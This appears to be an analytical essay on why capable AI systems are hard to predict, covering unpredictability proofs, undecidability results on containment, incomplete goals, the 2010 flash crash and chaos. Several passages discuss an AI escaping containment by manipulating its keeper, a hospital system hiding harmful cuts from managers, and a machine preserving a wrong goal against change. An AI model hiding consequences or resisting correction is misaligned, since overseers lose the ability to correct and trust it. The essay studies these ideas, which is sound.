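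Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote it into the code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, argue that nobody can take such knowledge for granted with trained systems. They consider three things a system's goal could be. It could be a summary of what the system tends to do, as when people say that rabbits want carrots and mean only that they tend to eat them. But then nobody can use the goal to predict the behaviour, because they have to know the behaviour first. It could be something the system picked up in training. In their example, developers train a robot to find the red square in a maze, and it learns to do so. Outside the maze, with a pot of red paint to hand, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to pursue red ground. Or the goal could be something engineers built in directly. They concede that this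 would solve the problem, but the most capable systems don't work this way. Training reduces an error score, and people can't tell from the score what the finished system will pursue in a new situation.

This seems right but incomplete, because people can also use the system's record. They can be sure that AlphaZero will play to win without examining its internals, since it has done so in a vast number of games and the next game will have the same rules. The robot's record doesn't justify the same confidence, because it came from mazes and the paint was new.

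### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a general proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction, and it is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
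2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof reaches a contradiction only if a person can predict all of the system's decisions, including those in which its superiority shows. A schoolchild can predict what a superintelligence will answer when someone sincerely asks it for 7 × 8 without being its equal. The proof therefore establishes that any given person will fail to predict some decisions, but people might still foresee most decisions, or the few that matter most to them. Yampolskiy allows for this, writing that unpredictability doesn't rule out forecasts that are better than random, but limits how good they can get.

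The argument that a person must be as smart as a system to predict its decisions assumes that the person has no help. Anyone with a copy of a chess program can find out its next move by running the copy on the same position, with the same settings and the same time to search. They can then play as well as the program without being a great player themselves. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry made a similar objection, that a person could in principle carry out all of Deep Blue's computations with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 190 years to reproduce one second of its search. Like Wiener's operator, they would understand the machine too late, long after the game had ended.

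Running a copy of a system is a good way to predict its decisions in chess. It is less reliable for an agent that works in the world, because the copy must receive the same inputs as the original. If the agent's fifth action depends on how a supplier answers its fourth, whoever runs the copy must guess the supplier's answer. Many models also generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge.

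In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of several dozen theorems and conjectures, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list Yampolskiy's earlier result on the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proved but not rigorously, and raise a question about the definition of "superhuman". That rating is fair. The argument is sound for a person who must foresee everything, alone and in time, but it weakens as each of these requirements is relaxed.

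### What people can still predict

People may be able to predict what a system will not do without understanding how it makes choices. Anyone can predict that Deep Blue won't move a rook diagonally, because the part of its program that lists possible moves doesn't include that one. Knowing this doesn't help anyone play like Deep Blue, so the chess argument doesn't rule out this kind of prediction. For someone who gives an agent control of a bank account, a guarantee that it can't empty the account may be worth more than an exact forecast of the order in which it will pay the bills.

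People can also rule out some outcomes because the laws of nature limit even a more capable system. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, whose rules people know well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly called it ridiculous to claim that people can make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, and wrote that they can at least work on excluding some possibilities.

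Broad features can be predictable even where details are not. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. For some rules, the only known way to learn the exact pattern after a thousand steps is to run all thousand. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and found that a simpler rule could sometimes describe how the blocks changed, without tracking each cell. In the same way, people predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. This approach could work for AI agents only if their behaviour has similar regularities. Even then, a single unusual action by an agent can matter far more than a single molecule in a gas usually does.

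Bostrom disagreed with Vinge. "I am not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold," he wrote in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He thought people could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would expand into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he thought economics would help predict their behaviour. He also expected their values to come from the people who built them. He suggested that the future would probably settle into a world containing as much as possible of whatever one plausible set of values favours. He added that people would have no reason to try to make the world after superintelligence turn out well if they could know nothing about it.

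This applies the reasoning of the observer who bets on Deep Blue to the whole future, and it too works only if people know the goal. Bostrom allowed in the same comment that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values if its makers made a serious mistake, and by 2003 such mistakes had become a large part of his worry. His dissent is still a good answer to anyone who thinks that greater intelligence makes prediction hopeless. If he is right, people who want to know what a superintelligence will bring about should spend less effort guessing its plans and more finding out what it is trying to achieve.

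### Closed games and the open world

How much a capable system can surprise people also depends on where it acts. In noughts and crosses, players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a person who knows the basic strategy can always get a draw, even against a superintelligence. Chess has far too many possibilities for anyone to go through, but its rules specify what counts as a move, whereas no rules specify everything an agent with a browser and a credit card could do.

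Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't think of all the strategies it might use. It argues that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses is predictable only as long as the board is all it can affect. If the player could make its transistors work as a radio and reach the internet, it might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The example is far-fetched, but the point is sound, because a computer that plays a simple game is still part of a complicated world. An agent that people have already connected to the internet could act outside the game without having to build a radio first.

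In a stronger kind of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of running river water over its surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. AlphaZero's chess falls short of this, since the grandmaster who had missed the bishop manoeuvre called it clever after seeing the calculations. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is even further from it because it is so easy to check. The Yang–Mills proof, which even its reviewers didn't claim to fully understand, comes closer.

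The strong kind is more likely in fields that people understand poorly. Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated, and people have often been surprised by the ways it can be exploited, so a superintelligence could probably influence people in ways that nobody has imagined. People in the tenth century also could not have anticipated the twentieth, though they had the same kind of brain as the people who lived in it. The strong kind is less likely in fields such as chemistry, where the main rules are known and hard to get around.

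A system can surprise people without being smarter than they are, by searching where they don't look. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI doing something unexpected are of this kind. This weakens the link between unpredictability and superintelligence, and a mediocre agent in an open environment may be harder to predict than a brilliant one playing chess.

### The theorem about harmful programs

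Computers, like people, are limited in what they can foresee. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no program, however powerful the computer running it, can correctly determine for every other program whether running it would harm people.

Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. This can be very hard even for a simple program. Suppose a program checks each even number from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. To know whether it will ever stop, we would have to know whether every such number is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. In 1936, Turing proved that no single method gives the right answer for every program and every input.

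Such proofs construct a program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains this with an AI model. Suppose a verifier could read any model's code and correctly determine whether all the model's outputs would be acceptable. Someone could then write a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model produces something unacceptable if the verdict is "acceptable", and only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "unacceptable". The verifier is wrong about this model either way, so no verifier can be right about all models. Turing's argument has the same form, with a program that stops exactly when the checker predicts that it won't.

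Alfonseca and colleagues get to harm by a slightly different route. They start by assuming that the examiner exists, as a function of a program R and an input D, where D can be as complex as the state of the world:

Harm(R, D) = true if running R on D harms humans, and false otherwise.

Next they take any program T and any input I, and define a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions:

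Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.

Then run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people.

The computer reaches the second instruction of HaltHarm(T, I), which harms people, if and only if T stops on I. Anyone who had the function Harm could therefore apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops, for every T and every I. Turing proved that nobody can do this, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligent program could run any program, as a general-purpose computer can, and that it could carry out at least one harmful operation. A perfect containment system would let the superintelligence act when its action is harmless and stop it otherwise. Such a system can't exist either, because it would have to compute Harm.

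The same limit applies to properties other than harm. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that for any property of what programs compute, no general procedure can determine which programs have it, as long as some do and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that by this theorem, people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

The press overstated the theorem. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the theorem's authors, announced in a news item, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, that controlling a superintelligent AI "would not be possible". The journal version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues' *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), is more careful than the news item or the 2016 text. It argues against "total" containment and adds that people can look for approximate solutions, with an error rate that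 may be as small as they like but never zero.

### One program or all programs

The theorem rules out a method that works for all possible programs, but assessing one particular program doesn't require such a method. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, so its behaviour is entirely predictable. The response compares this with mathematics, where no general procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem.

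The reasoning that rules out a general test for whether a program is harmful also rules out a general test for whether a program is a calculator. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that someone could write a program that behaves like a calculator only if some other program halts, and no method would classify all such programs correctly, yet engineers still make reliable calculators. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that their result also covers ordinary software. They observe that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, but people use their phones every day without this happening.

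Individual programs can still be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with busy beavers, tiny programs for an idealised computer that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. For programs with five internal states, the best example found wrote 4,098 symbols and took 47,176,870 steps. When the article appeared, about 40 other five-state programs seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration completed a computer-checked proof that no five-state program that stops runs for longer than the best example. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people solved this case after decades of work on programs far smaller than a modern AI model.

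Builders can also limit themselves to programs that can be proved harmless. A checker can approve a program only when it finds such a proof and reject everything else, including some harmless programs. It will then never approve a harmful program, provided that its definition of harm is right. Engineers already use this approach, called formal verification, for software on which lives depend. The error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues mention comes from requiring a checker to decide correctly about every program, so it does not apply to a program that has passed this kind of check.

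They doubt that formal verification will help with superintelligence, because it works for restricted programs with restricted inputs, such as those that schedule trains, while a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will need powerful sensors and a general programming language. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, and that engineers could design even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. People with pencil and paper can also execute any program in principle, but they don't execute random ones. CSER admits that the behaviour of complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

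CSER is right about what the theorem implies, but showing that a design is possible doesn't mean that anyone has built it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a language model with an external memory can already simulate any program, so today's systems are not of the restricted kind. They think developers should have to show that they can build something both highly intelligent and restricted. They also argue that even a predictor for one particular intelligent system is impossible. They hold that an agent can't know the result of its own deliberation without going through it, and that if a simple safety predictor existed, the agent could run it on itself and skip the deliberation. They admit that they can't derive the first premise from anything more basic, and it seems too strong. People often know for certain, without weighing it up, that they won't do something. A guest deliberating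 over what to say at dinner can be sure beforehand that they won't decide to stab the host.

### Designs that people can check

Melo and colleagues propose building systems that are easier to verify. They point out that a simple neural network always finishes, because it carries out a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all. This makes the question decidable, but trying every input is impractical. A sentence of 40 letters takes up 320 bits in the usual encoding, and 2^320 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real computers also fall outside Turing's theorem because their memory is limited, but checking every state of even a small computer would take a vastly larger one.

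Their more practical suggestion is a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Nobody then has to predict the model's outputs or understand how it works. But writing a program that recognises harm is hard, so the filter moves the problem without removing it.

Agents are harder to judge because they run a model in a loop that may have no fixed end, whereas a single run of the model finishes and the judge can look at the result. A judge that approves every action may also miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues recommend limiting the total number of steps, after which the system has to stop in one of a small number of final states that specialists have examined. The agent then can't take on tasks that need more steps. The limit makes it possible in principle for people to check whether the agent is safe but, as Melo and colleagues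 stress, doesn't make it safe.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to traits such as "intelligent", "contained" and "moral". The theorem covers what Fox calls semantic traits, which depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. A syntactic trait also depends on how the program gets to its outputs, for example on how long it takes, so two programs with identical outputs can still differ in it.

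Fox argues that the traits people want in AI systems are probably of this second type. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, few people would have called it intelligent, even if the answers had been the same. If a self-driving bus full of children has one second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car, it can't count as acting morally if it takes an hour to decide. And a program that writes a secret into its memory, erases it and then gives a harmless output has not kept the secret from someone who can read the memory. If this is right, Rice's theorem alone doesn't show that a general test for these traits is impossible.

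Fox's argument doesn't show that a general test for containment is possible. He proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable too, such as having a certain number of internal states and stopping on every input. He also agrees that if containment means that a program's outputs don't harm people, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, the trait is semantic and their conclusion follows. Their theorem therefore holds for the trait they defined, but whether it extends to the traits people have in mind is an open question.

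The most recent paper, Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), returns to a pessimistic view. It accepts Melo and colleagues' point that a single finite system that is sure to halt can be checked in principle. But no general verifier can always be right, cover every case and work in a reasonable time. The paper focuses on systems that rewrite themselves. Even if people have certified the present version of such a system, no general algorithm can determine whether the next version will also be safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe after a change.

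Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can have lasting guarantees only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he regards as narrow and not general. He also argues that having one general AI supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too. These conclusions go further than the theorem, which excludes only an algorithm that works for every rule of change. A developer could choose a particular rule under which no new version runs until it is proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such schemes and regards them as a sacrifice of generality. In a sense they are, since the system would have to forgo any improvement that it couldn't prove safe. How much capability it would lose is a practical question that can't be settled by computability theory.

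His result clarifies that a certificate applies only to the version of a system that people verified, so they have to verify the system again if it changes. Even a flawless proof about a program covers only the commands it can issue. In Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, harm is a routine labeled HarmHumans(). A real agent, however, sends an email or deletes a file, and whether that does harm depends on the world outside the program.

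## How can a decision that meets its goal do harm nobody foresaw?

People can be surprised by an action, by its consequences, or by both. Spectators couldn't tell where Deep Blue would move next, but they could expect its moves to end in a win. People can also foresee an action but not its consequences. Suppose an agent that manages a small firm's accounts asks to cancel a subscription that nobody has opened for a year, and the owner agrees. A month later a disk fails, and she learns that the subscription had been backing up the firm's files. Approving each of the agent's steps didn't protect her, because she didn't know what this one would lead to.

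The agent had met its goal of cutting costs. Such a decision can still do unforeseen harm because the goal leaves out something people care about, because fast systems react to one another, or because differences too small for anyone to measure grow into large ones.

### Goals that leave something out

King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. Bostrom's paperclip maker, an imagined AI that turns everything it can into paperclips because making them is its only goal, is an extreme case of the same problem. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically when such an incomplete goal does harm.

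In one model, the world contains several goods, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. A person gives a robot a goal that covers only some of these goods. The robot then raises its score on that goal as far as the resources allow.

If such a robot ever settles into a final state, every good that the goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to produce more of a good that the goal includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet.

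For example, suppose a hospital has a budget of 100 to split between operations (a) and aftercare (b). The true value to patients is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less value than the one before. The managers tell an AI system only to raise a.

| Operations (a) | Aftercare (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
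| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

If the hospital starts at 10 and 90, the system does only good until it reaches an even split, so a manager judging it by its record would have good reason to let it continue. After that, patients lose more than they gain from each further operation. Between the fourth row and the last, the number of operations rises by about 1 per cent while the value falls by more than 9 per cent, and the value can keep falling without limit.

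Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens with any incomplete goal, however the robot pursues it, if two conditions hold. The first is that any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The example meets this condition because it measures value with logarithms. If the true value were a + b, the total would stay at 100 however the system split the budget, and leaving b out of the goal would do no harm. The second condition is that at least one omitted good can fall low enough to matter. If the law required the hospital to spend at least 10 on aftercare, the true value could not drop below 6.80.

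The proof also assumes that the robot never stops trying to raise its score, but many real tasks have an end. A system told to raise operations to 60 and then stop would leave the hospital with a value of 7.78, only slightly below the best possible. The result applies better to goals that people set once and leave running, such as maximising sales or the time users spend on a site. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that chooses what people see online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they can include only two of these in the goal. Whichever two they pick, the total value ends up lower than at the start.

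One proposed remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything its goal omits. Any gain in its score is then a real gain. But the hospital has already spent its whole budget, so a system that had to leave aftercare alone couldn't add any operations. It is also hard to forbid a robot to change the many things that nobody has listed.

Their other proposal is to update the goal as its effects appear. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new goal or switches it off. Each new goal should mention the goods for which a little more would add the most value for the resources it uses. The managers would ask for more operations when operations were at 10 and aftercare at 90, and stop when both were at 50. If they looked late and found operations at 60 and aftercare at 40, they could ask for more aftercare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that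 small steps of this kind improve matters as long as some goods are worth more at the margin than others.

The proof relies on the robot not wasting anything. A robot that would destroy any amount of aftercare to gain a tiny fraction of an operation could do great harm before the first check, and the only safe choice would be never to switch it on. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react. If it moves 80 units of the budget between two checks, the managers see the split change from 10 and 90 to 90 and 10 without seeing the even split. The robot also must not hinder people from changing its goal.

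The model also assumes that people can see the whole state of the world at each check, including the goods they left out of the goal. This may be its least realistic assumption. Managers who forgot to mention aftercare may not be measuring it either. Bostrom's false utopia would be even harder to correct, because its inhabitants might no longer miss what they had lost.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

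On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the shares regulator (SEC), reconstructs what happened.

The day had started badly because of the debt crisis in Europe, and buyers were already scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It was selling the contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", and finished in 20 minutes. The company had previously needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account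 of price and time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and avoid holding much for long, were among the first buyers. Once they had built up about 3,300 contracts, they started to sell too. Much of the trading that followed was these firms passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

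This let the fund's program sell faster, because it used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. For every extra 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it could sell another 900 in the next, whether or not the buyers wanted to keep them. The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At the lowest point, the S&P 500 was down 8.58 per cent on the day and the Dow Jones index 9.16 per cent, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010).

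At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to rise. Nobody had to understand the crash for the pause to work. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose until about 2:51, when it finished its task.

Trading in individual shares got worse for a while after the E-Mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too sharply, so that people could check what was wrong. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed the buyers. Some orders to sell at any available price then matched only with placeholder bids, and shares sold for a cent. Other shares sold for 100,000 dollars. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to reasonable levels, and the exchanges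 later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The main indices closed about 3 per cent down.

None of these programs was intelligent. The one that started the selling followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and it achieved exactly what its owner had asked for. Its goal left out the price, so the crash is partly another case of a goal that omitted something important. But the fund could not have predicted the damage by studying its own program alone. It would also have needed to know how hundreds of other programs would respond, and how its own program would respond to them.

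### Markets with AI traders

AI agents could make such a crash worse without anyone attacking them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares under various market conditions. They then filled a simulated market with agents that traded as the models had answered. A large sale lowered the price by 2.6 per cent when no agents were present. With 300 agents based on a DeepSeek model, the same sale caused a flash crash, which they defined as a fall of at least 5 per cent, in 94 per cent of runs. These agents tended to sell once they were losing money, which lowered the price and left other agents losing money too.

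The researchers also simulated a crash about as deep as the one in 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall grew from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, and it reached 35.9 per cent when the agents made a decision every minute instead of every four. Agents based on another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, didn't react to price changes alone and made no difference. The exact figures are uncertain because the DeepSeek agents' behaviour in each market state was based on only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs with 300 agents that ended in a flash crash ranged from 40 to 100 per cent.

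Simple rules outside the models prevented the extra damage. One froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, and another stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. But when the second rule instead made the agent sell its shares at that point, as an ordinary stop-loss order does to limit an investor's losses, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, ruining nearly everyone.

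Agents that behave alike can also make a market steadier. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which agents based on Claude and Gemini models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more of these agents took part, the closer prices stayed to the fair value. The agents could tell how far the price was from that value and traded to close the gap, whereas Wang and Saxena's agents saw recent prices and their own gains or losses. The information agents react to seems to matter more than whether they react alike.

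Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in 2026 that AI agents responding in the same way "could amplify volatility in stress", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She said that investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank was considering whether markets need automatic halts for faulty AI models. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Breeden also thought it unrealistic for a person to check every action an agent takes. In the crash of 2010, the worst 15 seconds would have passed before a person could have read the first order, which supports her view.

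### Small errors that grow

Even if an AI had a complete goal and acted slowly and alone, some consequences would be impossible to foresee. In chaotic systems, small differences grow exponentially until they determine what happens. These systems can be unpredictable even if they follow exact laws and involve no chance.

AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a simple case. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After n bounces, an initial error e has become

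e × 5ⁿ

Twelve bounces multiply an error in the ball's starting position by about 244 million. An error the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper, and after that nobody can predict which way the ball will go. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

The weather is the standard example, though researchers still disagree about how far ahead it can be predicted. The usual estimate of two weeks goes back to a 1966 study in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. If errors always doubled at that rate, halving the errors in the starting measurements would always extend the forecast by five days. But in the full butterfly effect, the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement adds less time than the last, and at some point the forecast can't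 get any longer.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions of each forecast for 2020 until it matched the weather that had happened. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the best forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days. Forecasters can't do this for future weather because they would need to know the outcome first. The same starting conditions cut a different AI model's error by at most 21 per cent, so part of the gain came from cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes.

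*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models don't reproduce the butterfly effect at all, and traces this to training data that leave out small, fast movements of the air. The models learn how these movements usually affect the large patterns, but don't pick up the errors that grow from them. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, models trained on every detail behaved more like the real physics, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. So a forecaster can sometimes predict further ahead by ignoring detail. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's models learned from about 40 years. This is a reason to be careful about claiming where the limits of prediction lie, though it doesn't mean that there are none.

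### What chaos does to a superintelligence's plans

The same limits apply to a machine that plans ahead. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no amount of intelligence can recover information that chaos has destroyed. Their *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies this to a story people sometimes tell about a superintelligence locked in a box. The machine says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in his next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends in factories building weapons for the machine. The paper calls the idea ridiculous because the plan would at some point depend on something nobody can predict.

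They think chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. Groups of neurons can behave chaotically, so the errors in a simulated brain could become large in under a second. A machine might then be unable to test a thousand sentences on a copy of someone and pick the one that works. This is a fair point against perfect mind control, but it does little to rule out ordinary persuasion, since con artists succeed without simulating anyone's brain.

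The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman went further, arguing that intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans, so people with narrow AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligence in long-term planning. They pointed to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Heninger and Johnson find this suggestive but doubt the conclusion. They say that chief executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and that being slightly better at many hard predictions could add up to a large advantage.

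Critics' more basic objection is that an agent can control what it can't predict. Readers replying to *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that experts can keep a ball in play for days by catching it on the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable, avoiding the chaotic part of the table. A fast controller can also correct small errors before they grow, much as a person balances a broom on one hand without forecasting where it will be in a minute. A player who cared only about the score might open the machine and change the number. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet people manage to plan in the same chaotic world.

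Heninger and Johnson accept much of this. They write that it is hard to prove which real systems are chaotic, and that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or steer it. What remains of their argument depends on whether the machine can keep intervening. Chaos is a serious obstacle to a machine that can send only one message and must then rely on events unfolding as planned. An agent that reads the replies to its emails every few minutes needs much less foresight, because it can adjust. Chaos therefore works in people's favour only if they can cut the agent off.

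### As systems learn more

Greater ability makes an incomplete goal more dangerous if nothing else changes. A weak system might stop at getting the hospital to 60 and 40, while a stronger one would reach 99 and 1, and sooner. Yet the stronger system would also be better at predicting the effect on aftercare. If the managers ask what else a plan will change before they approve it, the system's knowledge can prevent harm that it would otherwise have made worse. The owner of the small firm would have kept her backups if the agent had checked what the subscription did and told her.

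The effects of interaction between agents are harder to judge. Wang and Saxena cite a simulation in which more capable models acted more alike, and they found that their own agents did more damage when the agents decided faster. Agents in groups can also learn bad habits, such as cheating, from one another. A better forecaster could notice a crowd of sellers forming, but in a market the forecast itself changes what people do. A credible warning that prices will collapse at 2:45 gives everyone a reason to sell at 2:40. Because automatic halts work without a forecast, they become more valuable as trading gets faster.

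Of the causes of unforeseen harm, chaos is the one that greater ability worsens least. Better forecasts could give people a few more days to leave the path of a hurricane, even if they never show which storms will form next year. Beyond the range of any forecast, an agent's decision may set off a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, but it may just as easily prevent one. The same is true of a person's decision to take a different bus. Chaos alone is no reason to expect an AI system's choices to turn out worse than anyone else's.

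A warning is useful only if it is honest and reaches people while they can still act on it. Disclosing the cuts to aftercare would not help the hospital's system meet its goal, since a manager who learned about them might stop it from scheduling more operations.

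## Can a machine have interests of its own?

A manager who hid the cuts to aftercare would probably be protecting a job or a bonus. The hospital's system has neither, and would hide them only to serve the goal its managers gave it. So a system can work against people without having interests of its own in the ordinary sense. But that sense combines several ideas, and the fear that machines will act independently doesn't depend on all of them.

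### Feelings, goals and predictions

An interest can be a felt want, like a thirsty dog's desire for water. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything, and in 2003 Bostrom wrote of the inner life of an artificial mind, "if it has one". An interest can also be a goal that a system pursues as an end in itself, although nobody chose to give it that goal. A machine could have such a goal without feeling anything.

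Talk of a system's interests may instead be just a good way to predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. You treat a thing as if it had beliefs and wants, work out what it ought to do given those, and see whether it does. Spectators who bet on the chess computer Deep Blue because it "wants" to win are taking this stance. It helps them a great deal because none of them could follow the computer's calculations. It wouldn't help them to suppose that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, since they can already use the law of gravity to predict when it will land.

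Philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have desires. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite the view that today's language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why even a superintelligence would need desires to play chess, write emails or direct air traffic, since most technology works without them.

Whether machines have interests of their own matters for how people should treat them, but a machine could be dangerous without any. It would only have to steer towards a result people don't want and find another route when they block the first. A goal that nobody chose could make it do this, and so could a mechanism that isn't really a goal but makes the machine behave as if it had one. Samuel denied that machines have a will, but even if he is right that they have no feelings, they could still be dangerous.

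### Would a machine keep a bad goal?

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a system with the wrong goal would not drop it, even if it noticed the mistake. An agent compares its options, including the option of changing a goal, by the goals it has at the time. If an agent wants X, and would bring about less of X if it wanted Y instead, it would judge the change to be bad by its current goal.

Bostrom offered the reassurance that a machine that starts out friendly will stay friendly, just as a true friend wouldn't turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you. But the same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It might fully understand that its makers had wanted something else, and it would still judge a change of goal by the number of paperclips that would result.

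Gallow finds some support for the idea that an agent will tend to keep its desires, even when people know nothing about what those desires are. In his example, the agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Because the agent may also care whether its desires change, getting a with new desires counts as a third outcome. If the agent's ratings of the three outcomes are independent and come from the same random process, there is a two-in-three chance that the best one requires keeping its desires. But changing desires can sometimes help an agent get what it wants. A negotiator who wants the best price, for example, may get it by becoming someone who really would rather walk away than compromise.

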